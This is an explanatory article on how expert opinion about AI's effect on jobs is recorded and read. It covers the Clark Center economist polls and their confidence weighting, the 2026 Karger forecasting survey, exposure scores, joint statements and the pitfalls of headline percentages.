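# Measuring Expert Opinion on AI and Jobs: Surveys, Joint Statements, Quotes and Claims of Consensus

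## What can experts be asked about AI and jobs, and where are their answers recorded?

Expert opinion on AI and jobs is what economists, AI researchers and other specialists believe AI will do to employment and pay. Governments and companies rely on it because most of AI's effect on jobs is still to come, and today's job figures cannot show what more capable systems will do in 2030 or 2050. The public learns what experts think through polls, numerical forecasts, signed statements and remarks in the press.

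In 2026 these records seemed to contradict one another. In March, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reported that the median economist surveyed expected the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall only slightly, from 62.6% in 2025 to 61.0% by 2030. In May, the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school asked its standing panel of economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. Almost two-thirds were uncertain, with votes weighted by stated confidence, according to the center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* In July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

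An economist can consistently expect little effect from AI, be unsure about its effects, and be alarmed by it, because the forecast, the poll and the statement covered different things. The forecast concerned labor force participation in the United States by 2030, the poll concerned unemployment in rich countries over a decade, and the statement concerned what AI "may" and "could" do. Daron Acemoglu of MIT took part in the May poll and also signed the July statement, as Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) noted.

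### What "taking jobs" can mean

Displacement is the loss of particular jobs or tasks to AI, not counting any new jobs. The net employment effect is the number of jobs lost because of AI minus the number created. Two official statistics count people instead of jobs, and both depend on the labor force, which is everyone who is working or looking for work. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force without a job. The labor force participation rate is the share of adults who are in the labor force. An unemployed person who stops looking for work is therefore no longer counted as unemployed, and the participation rate falls. Wages and hours can also change without anyone losing a job.

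A hypothetical country illustrates the difference. It has 160 adults, of whom 100 are in the labor force (95 with jobs and 5 looking for one) and 60 are outside it (students, parents at home and pensioners). AI then eliminates 30 of the 95 jobs. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| | Before AI | 30 new jobs appear | 11 new jobs appear; the rest keep looking | 11 new jobs appear; the rest stop looking |
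|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement (jobs) | – | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Net employment effect (jobs lost minus jobs created) | – | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| People with jobs | 95 | 95 | 76 | 76 |
| People looking for a job | 5 | 5 | 24 | 4 |
| People outside the labor force | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Unemployment rate | 5% | 5% | 24% | 5% |
| Participation rate | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 50% |

In the last column, 19 displaced workers have stopped looking for work, and so has one of the five people who were looking before. The labor force has shrunk by a fifth, to 80, and four of those 80 are job seekers, so the unemployment rate is still 5%. A forecaster who had predicted "no rise in unemployment" would be right, and so would one who had predicted that AI would eliminate nearly a third of all jobs. These rates also don't measure pay or hours. The 30 new jobs in the second column might all pay half the old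 wage, or offer two days' work a week.

Actual job counts and unemployment rates can diverge in the same way. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, while unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). One bank economist in the article pointed to an aging workforce and lower immigration, so these figures don't measure AI's effect, but they show how poorly a job count predicts the unemployment rate.

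Many published opinions are easier to reconcile once it is clear which outcome each one describes. In October 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate of displacement. An earlier Goldman forecast put the rise in unemployment at about half a percentage point while workers adjust (Transformer, *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*). A person who loses a job and finds another within weeks counts fully in the displacement figure but hardly at all in the unemployment rate. When the Wall Street Journal asked 16 economists about the net effect, half expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth (beSpacific, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). "No net change", the second column of the table, is compatible with any amount of upheaval. The labor economist Guy Berger, for example, is "reasonably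 confident" both that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment and that it will cause large and often very unpleasant gross disruption (*Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, 2026).

Some members of the Clark Center's panel objected to being asked about unemployment, in comments published beside their votes. Erik Hurst of Chicago Booth wrote that labor-displacing technologies have historically reduced labor force participation rather than raised unemployment, and James Stock of Harvard thought a fall in participation was more likely this time too. Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley was more confident that inequality would rise than that unemployment would. An economist with such views can disagree with a statement about unemployment and still expect AI to harm workers substantially.

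### Why exposure to AI is not a forecast of job loss

Much of the debate relies on another kind of number, the exposure score. Researchers typically split an occupation into tasks, judge whether AI could help with or do each one, and average the results. *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper from OpenAI, made the method famous. According to The Argument's summary, its main finding was that 80% of jobs could have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% could have at least half exposed. A task counted as exposed if a language model, alone or with added software, could cut the time needed to do it by at least half. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) similarly defines exposure as working time that current AI could save.

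Saving time on a task can affect workers in different ways. An accountant who finishes a tax return in half the time may serve twice as many clients or go home earlier, or the firm may dismiss a colleague. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* warns that public discussion combines partial automation, higher productivity and lost jobs into a single indicator. Researchers do not always avoid this either. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, presents its exposure score as a measure of "displacement risk".

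There is also a dispute about whether the scores measure one thing at all. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five of them in July 2026. As Slok (2026), in *AI Exposure*, describes them, they draw on:

- records of what people in each job do with Anthropic's chatbot Claude;
- the same kind of records for Microsoft's Copilot;
- human experts' judgments of which job skills AI could in theory perform;
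- ChatGPT's grades of its own usefulness for each task;
- mentions of AI in millions of job advertisements.

Slok found that the last three, which he calls theoretical, give systematically higher scores than the two based on use, because they ignore whether anyone has adopted the technology or would find it worth the cost. The label "theoretical" fits job advertisements poorly, since they record what employers ask for. The gaps were widest for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, whom commentators often call at risk. A week later, in Apollo's *How exposed is your job to AI?* (2026), he added that the scores agreed for hairdressers and dancers. He says the scores differ for highly exposed jobs because those jobs mix tasks that AI can do with tasks that are hard to automate.

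His conclusion that there is "no consensus" about what exposure means goes somewhat too far. Correlations between the measures, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means moving in perfect step, suggest more agreement than that. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.83 between two theoretical scores. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) finds 0.64 between a theoretical score and Anthropic's score across 756 occupations, though some of that agreement may arise because Anthropic's score combines theoretical capability with usage data. Usage data also differ by source. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) finds that successive rounds of Anthropic's data correlate above 0.85 with one another, but only between 0.43 and 0.79 with data from Copilot, ChatGPT and a population survey. So the scores broadly agree on which occupations are more exposed but disagree about how much, particularly for the most exposed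 occupations. That level of agreement is good enough for some purposes. EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, analyzes current job losses using five different scores, and a Brookings review judged its broad conclusions generally robust to the choice of score.

An exposure score, even a perfect one, is not a job forecast, so it is wrong to cite one as what "experts predict." Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* calls the scores "conjecture" and points out that studies built on them struggle to separate the effects of AI from everything else that affects the economy. Economists also do not seem to base their forecasts on exposure. Karger and colleagues asked respondents which occupations would grow by 2030, compared the answers with the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and saw no relationship. The comparison is rough, because each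 person ranked only ten occupation groups and job growth depends on much besides AI.

### Three questions inside one opinion

A view about AI and jobs usually combines answers to three questions: how capable AI will become, how fast firms will adopt it, and what adoption will do to work. Karger and colleagues also complain that debates mix distinct questions, though they include adoption in the question of economic effects and treat government policy as a separate question.

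In *The AI Labor Debate*, Teddy Tawil (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, breaks the most pessimistic position into three premises: AI will soon manage most white-collar tasks, employers will quickly use it in place of people, and too few new jobs will follow. He calls those who hold this position, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, "the alarmed". Anyone who rejects one premise can reject the conclusion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the speed, since they expect technical weaknesses and slow-moving organizations to spread the change over decades. The investor Marc Andreessen rejects the shortage of new jobs. All three might well answer "disagree" in a poll on mass unemployment, and the results would not show that their reasons differ. A leap in AI's abilities next year would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument but not Andreessen's.

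The two forecasts furthest apart in this debate also merge separate questions. Amodei has predicted that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while Goldman forecasts a rise of half a percentage point. Transformer attributes the difference to disagreements over how capable AI will become and how quickly it will spread. Tawil's third premise, job creation, also matters, because even capable AI that spreads quickly raises unemployment only if displaced people fail to find other work.

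Questioners can let respondents make their own assumptions about how far AI will advance, or try to separate those assumptions from forecasts of its effects. The Clark Center's statement mentioned only "use of artificial intelligence over the next ten years", which Acemoglu explained he took to mean current ways of designing and deploying AI. A respondent who pictured far stronger systems in 2035 was in effect answering a different question. Karger and colleagues collected both unconditional forecasts, which take everything into account, including doubt about how fast AI will advance, and conditional forecasts, which describe what would happen if a stated scenario came true. They told respondents that the scenarios described what AI can do, not how widely firms use it. This let them see that economists gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 but still expected the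 economy to stay close to its past trends.

### Four kinds of record

Surveys, joint statements, quotes and claims of consensus differ in who chooses the question, who chooses the people who answer it, and how they account for people who stay silent.

| Record | Who chooses the question? | Who chooses the speaker? | Does silence leave a trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree-or-disagree poll | The organizer, who writes one statement for all | The organizer, who appoints a panel in advance | Yes, if the organizer publishes it; the Clark Center does so by name |
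| Numerical forecast | The researchers, who fix the outcome and the date | The researchers invite; the invited decide whether to take part | Usually as a total of invitations and replies |
| Joint statement | The organizers, who write the text | The organizers approach people; signers decide | No |
| Quote | The journalist, or the speaker | The journalist, or a speaker who volunteers | No |

The Clark Center's page for the unemployment question lists four panel members, including the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus, as "Did Not Answer", so readers can see how much of the panel is missing. They can't do this with a joint statement, which is a fixed text that people may sign but not amend or vote against. An economist whose name is absent from the July statement may have refused to sign, never opened the email, or never been asked. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution thought the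 call for policymakers to act now was absurd, but readers know this only because he said so on X.

Quotes are the least exact record of what experts think. An article may leave out the question the speaker was answering, and it can even name the wrong speaker. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the quote in its headline to the economist Anton Korinek, but the organizers' release attributes it to Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR. A quote list collects such remarks as evidence of expert opinion, and the person who compiles it chooses every speaker.

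### Which experts, and how many of them

The target population is the whole group whose opinion a survey or claim is meant to describe. The sampling frame is the list from which researchers draw the people they invite. Karger and colleagues built their frame of economists from researchers who had published on AI, growth and technology, speakers at conferences on AI and the economy, faculty at the 100 top-ranked institutions, and a separate group of well-known economists. A labor economist who works for a trade union and seldom publishes belongs to the population of economists but is probably not on that list.

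Researchers have not settled which experts to survey. Labor economists know how workers and firms responded to earlier machines, while AI developers know more about what the next systems will do, but they also have products to sell. Karger and colleagues also surveyed AI policy researchers and superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments and need not be experts in either field. Berger, who has studied labor markets professionally, begins his list of views by saying that he is not an expert on AI or its impact on the labor market.

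Whether the experts surveyed are AI specialists or economists may matter less than headlines suggest. When Karger and colleagues asked both groups the same question, the median AI specialist from industry and policy forecast 61.1% labor force participation in 2030, and the median economist forecast 61.0%. Transformer, by contrast, describes a split between people who build AI, who expect it to eliminate many millions of jobs, and people who study labor markets, who do not. Chief executives who give interviews are a poor sample of the people who work on AI.

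A consensus claim is an assertion that a large share of a defined group of experts accepts a stated proposition. "Experts agree that AI will destroy jobs" is too vague to meet this definition, because the experts could be economists or engineers, "destroy jobs" could refer to several rows of the table of 100 workers, and "agree" could mean 51% or 95%. A count of signatures alone doesn't show what share of a group agrees. The July statement was approaching 2,000 signatures within days, Axios reported, and the signers included the technology investor Reid Hoffman and the historian Niall Ferguson. Calculating the share of economists who signed would require removing everyone who is not an economist, then dividing by the total number of economists, including those who never saw the text.

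## How do agree-or-disagree polls of economists work, and what have they found?

Since 2014, the Clark Center, formerly the Initiative on Global Markets (IGM), has asked its panel of American economists whether they agree or disagree with statements about automation and AI. The results are easy to quote, but they depend heavily on how the statements are worded and how the percentages are calculated.

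### From a draft sentence to a published vote

The panel's members are senior professors at elite American research universities. The Initiative on Global Markets (2014) chose them to cover the major fields of economics and to include Democrats, Republicans and independents, as well as older and younger scholars. It argued that about 40 opinions can reflect a wider population if the sample is representative. It is doubtful that this panel is, because the organizers picked its members for their distinction, not at random.

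Anyone may suggest a topic, and panelists often do, but faculty at the center decide the final statement. They usually send the panel a draft first and get back a handful of suggested clarifications. Each member then receives the statement by email, may consult any source, and chooses one of five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The middle answer, "uncertain", is for economists who know the subject but find the evidence on that exact claim ambiguous, while those who feel unqualified to vote can choose a separate option, "no opinion". Members also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a short comment. The center publishes each member's answer, confidence rating and comment under their name.

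Respondents can misread even carefully drafted statements. In 2017 David Autor of MIT voted "agree" on a statement about compensating displaced workers, but according to a note beside his vote, he had misread it and meant to vote "strongly agree."

Words for the size of an effect cause more trouble. Since September 2022 the center has used only two, according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*. An effect is "substantial" if it is large enough to matter for the behavior involved, and "measurable" if its direction is clear but experts might differ over whether it is substantial. Neither definition sets a number, so one panelist may call a rise of one percentage point in unemployment substantial, while another may require three. Someone who expects a small rise can therefore answer "disagree". Antonio Fatás of INSEAD, who sits on the center's European panel, called "substantial"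 the key word in his comment to the Clark Center on a statement about economic growth, because he thought growth would probably be higher but not by much.

### How confidence weighting works

Confidence weighting means counting each respondent's vote in proportion to the confidence he or she reports. To find the weighted share of "agree", the center adds up the confidence scores of everyone who agreed and divides by the total of all the scores.

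| Panelist | Vote | Confidence | Share of the weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Agree | 2 | 10% |
| Ben | Agree | 3 | 15% |
| Carla | Uncertain | 10 | 50% |
| David | Disagree | 5 | 25% |
| Eve | Did not answer | – | – |

Two of the four voters (50%) agree. After weighting, agreement falls to 25% and "uncertain" rises to 50%. As a share of all five panelists, agreement is 40%. A journalist could report any of the three agreement figures as "the share of economists who agree".

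In *Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2017 poll, the Clark Center asked 42 economists whether they agreed that robots and AI were likely to increase long-term unemployment substantially if labor market institutions and job training stayed the same. Sixteen agreed, 12 were uncertain, nine disagreed and five did not vote or had no opinion.

| Method | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | No vote |
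|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all 42 panelists | 38% | 29% | 21% | 12% |
| Share of the 37 who voted | 43% | 32% | 24% | – |
| Weighted by confidence | 43% | 31% | 26% | – |

Excluding the non-voters changed agreement by five points, and weighting the answers by confidence then barely changed it. Weighting matters only when one side is more confident than another, and average confidence was between 5 and 6 in all three groups.

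With a small panel, though, a weighted percentage can represent very few people. In the May 2026 poll on unemployment, agreement made up 9% of the confidence-weighted vote. If the 41 economists who answered had an average confidence of about 5, as in 2017, that 9% is about 18 points, which could come from two economists with a confidence of 9 or six with a confidence of 3.

The meaning of a confidence rating is also unclear when the answer is "uncertain". In the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, Caroline Hoxby of Stanford chose "uncertain" with a confidence of 10 and explained, "I am confident that this is uncertain." Richard Thaler of Chicago Booth chose the same answer with a confidence of 1, adding "who knows?" When answers were weighted by confidence, Hoxby's counted ten times as much as Thaler's. In May 2026, Iván Werning of MIT told the Clark Center that his answer on whether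 AI would reduce the earnings of high-skilled workers was a "guesstimate", given with low confidence because uncertainty was high, so his doubt reduced the weight of his vote instead of increasing it as Hoxby's had.

### Statements and results from 2014 to 2026

In the first poll, in February 2014, the panel considered the statement "Advancing automation has not historically reduced employment in the United States." Of the 45 members, 34 agreed and only one, Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley, disagreed. Agreement was the reassuring answer here, but in the later polls on unemployment it is the worrying one. Despite their near-unanimity, members differed somewhat over what the statement meant. Autor agreed strongly but wrote that automation had reduced employment temporarily. William Nordhaus of Yale would have preferred the word "unemployment", because people who grow richer may choose to work less.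 The panel split on a second statement that day, that information technology and automation were a central reason for stagnant median wages, with 15 agreeing, 13 uncertain and nine disagreeing.

The table gives the weighted results of that first poll and of the later ones on jobs and pay.

| Poll | Statement, in short | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Automation has not reduced US employment in the past | 88% | 8% | 4% |
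| September 2017 | Robots and AI are likely to increase long-term unemployment substantially if institutions and training stay fixed | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| May 2026 | AI will substantially raise unemployment within ten years | 9% | about 66% | 25% |
| May 2026 | AI will reduce the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers within ten years | 51% | 36% | 13% |

In May 2026 the panel was most united on a third statement, that AI will make the returns to education substantially less certain. According to the Clark Center, 69% agreed.

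The Clark Center had used the same statements on earnings and education in late 2023, so the comments of people who replied both times are comparable, though the two examples here are too few to show a trend. In 2023 Daron Acemoglu of MIT wrote that, on the evidence so far, AI was not successfully taking over the tasks of highly skilled workers. In 2026 he made an exception for coding. Larry Samuelson of Yale wrote in 2023 that AI "may" depress the earnings of many highly skilled workers and "may" create new opportunities; in 2026 he wrote "will" in both places.

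Agreement with the earnings statement is also weaker evidence of pessimism than it seems. Chicago Booth's *Erased workers* lists Christopher Udry of Northwestern as agreeing in the earlier poll, with the comment that AI would harm some specialties and help others. Robert Shimer of the University of Chicago agreed in 2026 and made almost the same comment. Neither comment implies that high-skilled workers will lose on balance.

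In another poll, *AI and Growth*, the Clark Center asked its European panel whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in the US and Western Europe within ten years. Several members objected to using unemployment as the measure, as some Americans later did. Elias Papaioannou of London Business School was unsure about unemployment but firmly expected labor force participation to fall. Jan Pieter Krahnen of Goethe University Frankfurt thought that changing jobs would be more common than losing them. The US panel voted only on the growth statement. It was less uncertain about growth than about jobs, with 47% of its weighted vote uncertain, compared with about two-thirds in the unemployment poll.

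### Why 38% and 9% do not make a trend

The fall in agreement from 38% in 2017 to 9% in 2026 does not show that economists have stopped worrying about AI and unemployment, mainly because almost every part of the statement changed. The figures were also calculated differently, since 38% is the unweighted share of the whole panel and 9% is a weighted share of the votes. The weighted figure for 2017 is 43%, so using the same method for both years makes the fall look larger.

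| | September 2017 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "Holding labor market institutions and job training fixed" | None |
| Cause | "rising use of robots and artificial intelligence" | "Use of artificial intelligence" |
| Period | None | "over the next ten years" |
| Claim | "is likely to increase substantially" | "will lead to a substantial increase in" |
| Outcome | "the number of workers in advanced countries who are unemployed for long periods" | "the unemployment rates in advanced countries" |

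Most of these differences made the 2017 statement easier to agree with. It covered robots as well as AI, had no deadline, and said "likely" where the later statement said "will". Most importantly, it assumed that schools, training programs and labor laws would not change in response, which would leave displaced workers with fewer ways back into work. Patrick Honohan of Trinity College Dublin, who received the same wording on the European panel, told the Clark Center that ruling out such changes "loads the question in direction of unemployment".

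The unemployment rate also does not measure how long people stay unemployed. If five workers in every hundred are jobless at any time, the rate is 5% whether they are five new people each month or the same five all year. Only in the second case is anyone unemployed for long. An economist could therefore accept the 2017 statement and reject the 2026 one without having changed their mind.

Some comments suggest that this happened. Samuelson agreed in 2017 with a confidence of 8, but added that suitable institutions and retraining could do much to limit unemployment. In 2026, with the condition gone, he wrote that AI would probably open up many new jobs, as earlier technologies had. Oliver Hart of Harvard agreed in 2017 but doubted that unemployment would stay high in the long run. In 2026 he expected "substantial dislocation" but thought people would find other jobs. Both seem to have held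 much the same view in both years.

Changes in the panel do not explain the fall either. Of the 42 members in 2017, 33 were still there in 2026. The nine who left had been slightly more skeptical than the rest, with three disagreeing and two agreeing. Among those who stayed, 14 had agreed in 2017, and 13 of them answered again in 2026. If all 13 had agreed again, they would have made up about a third of those answering. The weighted share who agreed was 9%, so most of the 13 must have answered differently, unless they had almost no confidence in their votes. The only member who strongly agreed in 2017, Abhijit Banerjee of MIT, and the only one who strongly disagreed, Nordhaus, both skipped the 2026 poll.

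Many individual economists gave different answers to the two questions. The change in wording may explain this, but some economists may also have become less worried. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that gave each wording to a random half of the same group.

### The same question in Australia

One month after the 2017 poll, the Economic Society of Australia (ESA) put the question to its own panel. It kept the wording but replaced "advanced countries" with "Australia", according to ESA's *Robots, artificial intelligence and the 'future of work'* (2017). Of the 33 economists who replied, six agreed (18%), eight were uncertain (24%) and 19 disagreed (58%). In the US poll, more panelists agreed than disagreed.

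Borland, in *Robots, Artificial Intelligence and the 'Future of Work'*, compared these results with American figures of 38%, 29% and 21%. The American figures are shares of the full panel, including people who did not vote, while every Australian in the count gave an answer. Among Americans who voted, 43% agreed and 24% disagreed. Using those shares widens the gap in agreement from 20 points to 25 and slightly narrows the gap in disagreement. Borland uses a different basis for the statement about compensating workers, where he gives US agreement as 88%. That is close to the share of voters (33 of 37) but well above the share of the full panel (33 of 42, or 79%).

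He suggests two reasons for the gap on unemployment. More Americans may have taken the fixed-institutions condition seriously, and Australians had not recently lived through anything like the Great Recession. The published comments give the first reason little support. Four Australians and three Americans discussed the condition, and only one of those Americans agreed with the statement. John Quiggin, an Australian who agreed, called the fixed institutions "the crucial factor". But some Australians did set the condition aside. Saul Eslake disagreed with the statement and said he had not read the stipulation about training too narrowly.

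The switch to "Australia" probably mattered too. James Morley strongly disagreed partly because most Australian workers live in large cities with other jobs available, rather than in an equivalent of the American rust belt. That reason to expect less unemployment is specific to Australia, so it would not have helped him answer a question about all advanced countries.

Not all the Australians who disagreed were optimistic about work. Paul Frijters thought displaced workers would mostly end up outside the labor force or in hidden unemployment, though he expected their number to be small. Deborah Cobb-Clark also thought robots might leave people without work but not counted as unemployed.

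### Three headlines from one result

The May 2026 result on unemployment was 9% agree, 25% disagree and about 66% uncertain. All three of these headlines are arithmetically correct:

- "91% of economists' votes do not support the claim that AI will substantially raise unemployment"
- "75% of economists' votes do not reject the claim that AI will substantially raise unemployment"
- "Among economists who take a side, 74% reject the claim that AI will substantially raise unemployment"

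The first and third sound reassuring, and the second sounds alarming. The first counts the uncertain votes as disagreement, and the second counts them as agreement. The third is the most misleading because it drops them and divides 25 by 34, which turns a quarter of the vote into three-quarters. Under the center's definition, an economist who answers "uncertain" has taken the position that the evidence does not settle the matter.

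Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reported the uncertain majority in its title and gave all three shares in the text. That is the fairest way to present the poll, but even the full result doesn't show how likely each economist thinks a large rise in unemployment is. Someone who puts the chance at 30% could reasonably answer "disagree", because a large rise is less likely than not, or "uncertain", because 30% is far from zero. A government deciding whether to expand unemployment insurance would want to know that probability.

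Panelists also differ in how much doubt it takes to make them choose "uncertain". In the US poll for the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, Darrell Duffie of Stanford said he chose "agree" despite his uncertainty because higher income was his median scenario. Someone with the same doubts but a stricter standard would have chosen "uncertain". A two-thirds vote for "uncertain" may therefore mean that economists have little idea what will happen, or that many lean one way but think the evidence is too weak to say so.

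### Other polls, other horizons

In the Wall Street Journal's June 2026 survey, by contrast, none of the 16 economists appears as uncertain. Eight answered "no net change", five "losses" and three "growth". Unlike "uncertain", "no net change" is a forecast, so events can prove it wrong. The sample is also so small that if two economists had moved from "no net change" to "losses", losses would have been the most common answer, by seven to six.

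A year earlier, 47% of chief economists expected AI to cause net job losses, according to the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists Warn Global Growth Under Strain from Trade Policy Shocks* (2025). That is well above the Journal's 31% (five in 16), but the Forum surveyed a different group of economists at a different time. It is also much higher than the Clark Center's 9%, mainly because a net loss of jobs need not be "substantial" or raise the unemployment rate.

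In 2026, the research firm Pulsenomics polled more than 100 US economists and labor market experts in a survey sponsored by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. The survey covered only the year ahead. Respondents expected unemployment to stay fairly low and job postings to remain largely flat, but disagreed much more about AI. For the next year, 57% expected downward pressure on the wages of college-educated workers, and 34% expected it for workers without a degree.

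The 57% is close to the 51% of the Clark Center's weighted vote that expected AI to reduce the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers, but the two questions differ. Mild, temporary pressure on wages within a year would be enough for a yes to Indeed, while the Clark Center's statement covers a decade and requires harm to "substantial numbers" of people. An economist who expects a difficult year for graduates followed by a recovery could say yes to Indeed and no to the Clark Center, and one who thinks AI will spread slowly could do the opposite. The one-year forecast has the advantage of being testable against wage data in 2027.

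The Clark Center did not poll its economists on AI and jobs again in the autumn of 2026. Its US panel voted on other subjects, such as Social Security, defense procurement and work permits for foreign graduates. The recent polls listed in the Clark Center's *European Economic Experts Panel* by late October did not cover AI and employment either. At the end of November, the US panel's votes on AI and unemployment were therefore half a year old.

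## How are numerical forecasts of AI's effect on work collected?

Numerical forecasts include probabilities, which agree-or-disagree polls leave out. When Karger and colleagues asked economists about the US unemployment rate at the beginning of 2030, the median forecast was 5.0%, and the median economist gave a 10% chance of a rate above 7.8%. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), predicted that the survey's results would remain "the best set of estimates we have" for some time.

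### Sixteen numbers for one question

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (staff of AI companies and policy researchers at think tanks), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average. Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour and could win one of ten $500 prizes for the best written reasons. The organizers offered no reward for accuracy, which would have been hard to pay because half of the long-range questions concern 2050.

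For example, the survey's question on labor force participation included a chart of past rates and an exact definition of the rate, which covers civilians aged 16 and over outside institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. It also specified which official data series would settle the question. Respondents were to enter 0% if the United States would have no civilian population left. Such resolution criteria prevent later arguments about whether a forecast came true.

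Respondents then gave quantile forecasts, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. These are the economists' median answers for the beginning of 2030:

| Participation rate in 2030 | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 57.3% | 61.0% | 65.0% |
| If AI progress is slow | – | 61.5% | – |
| If AI progress is moderate | – | 60.7% | – |
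| If AI progress is rapid | 54.7% | 59.3% | 62.3% |

In the top row, the typical economist saw a 10% chance of a rate below 57.3%, a 50% chance of a rate below 61.0%, and a 10% chance of a rate above 65.0%. Respondents gave eight more numbers for 2050 and explained their reasoning in writing.

Even exact criteria may not match the labels readers see. Respondents also forecast how many people would work in "business and analytical", "skilled trade and industrial", and "care and service" occupations. Karger and colleagues call the first two groups white-collar and blue-collar. But the official data behind these questions sort workers by industry, so an accountant at a car factory counts as blue-collar.

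### Three versions of 2030

A conditional forecast is useful only if respondents imagine roughly the same condition. The survey therefore described in some detail three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take a person a day | AI handles almost all of those that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
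| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated labs with human assistants quickly improve products such as solar cells | AI cuts years of research to months or days |
| Household robots | Load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Load them in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and repair the plumbing |
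| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

An ability counted only if AI was as reliable as a human professional and cost no more than that professional's pay for the same amount of time. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used, so a forecast for the rapid scenario includes the respondent's guess about how far regulation, social norms or slow integration would keep AI out of workplaces.

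Respondents gave these probabilities indirectly. They imagined a panel of experts at the end of 2030 and gave the chance that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. They had also read the results of an earlier survey, in which experts expected 47.9% of such panelists to choose "moderate", 29.8% "slow" and 22.3% "rapid". The economists' 47.4% for moderate progress is close to the first of those figures, although the two measure different things. An economist who was sure of that split among panelists should have put the chance that "moderate" would be the most common choice near 100%. The similarity may be a coincidence, but some respondents may have relied on the earlier results.

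Another difficulty is that the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, while the labor forecasts are for the beginning of that year, before the most advanced systems in the scenario need to exist. Small effects in the 2030 forecasts are thus partly a result of the survey's design. The 2050 forecasts leave plenty of time for effects to appear, but the scenarios specify nothing after 2030, so a respondent could assume slow progress until then and a great leap in 2035.

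Each of the three scenarios also combines office skills with robotics, so none matches a world in which AI outperforms every paralegal but robots still struggle with dishes. Karger and colleagues report that respondents who departed from the descriptions usually imagined a world like this, with faster progress in thinking tasks than in robotics.

### What each group forecast

At the start of 2025, participation was 62.6% and unemployment was 4.0%. The table gives each group's median unconditional forecast, with its rapid-scenario forecast in brackets.

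| | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Unemployment, 2030 | Unemployment, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% (59.3%) | 58.3% (55.0%) | 5.0% (6.0%) | 5.0% (6.0%) |
| AI experts | 61.3% (60.0%) | 59.7% (54.0%) | 4.8% (7.0%) | 5.0% (8.0%) |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% (59.0%) | 58.2% (54.6%) | 4.6% (6.0%) | 5.0% (5.7%) |
| General public | 62.0% (60.2%) | 60.0% (58.0%) | 4.3% (5.4%) | 4.8% (6.0%) |

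The study's charts sometimes differ from these figures by a few tenths of a point because they leave out anyone with an incomplete set of forecasts. In the charts, for example, the AI experts' unconditional forecast for 2030 is 61.1%. The economists' figures are also weighted to correct for uneven response, and this lowered their 2050 forecast for the rapid scenario from 58.0% to 55.0%.

Every group expected faster AI progress to lower labor force participation and raise unemployment. In the rapid scenario for 2050, the economists and AI experts differed by one percentage point on participation and two on unemployment.

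Together, the two rates show roughly how many people would have jobs. About 60 of every 100 adults had jobs in early 2025 (62.6 × 0.96), and about 52 would in the economists' rapid scenario for 2050 (55.0 × 0.94). Yet the unemployment rate would rise by only two points. Some Clark Center panelists had this kind of outcome in mind when they objected to a question about unemployment.

Dario Amodei has predicted unemployment of 10–20%. Even assuming rapid AI progress, which both groups considered unlikely, the median economist gave only a 10% chance that unemployment would be above 9.9% at the beginning of 2030. For the median AI expert, the equivalent threshold was 10.8%. Both groups therefore considered the bottom of Amodei's range unlikely in that scenario.

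The economists' median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for participation in 2050 were 50.0% and 65.0% unconditionally, and 45.5% and 61.0% in the rapid scenario. The rapid-scenario range is about four points lower but hardly wider. Karger and colleagues still report much greater uncertainty under rapid progress because they use a pooled distribution, which reflects disagreement between economists as well as each economist's own uncertainty.

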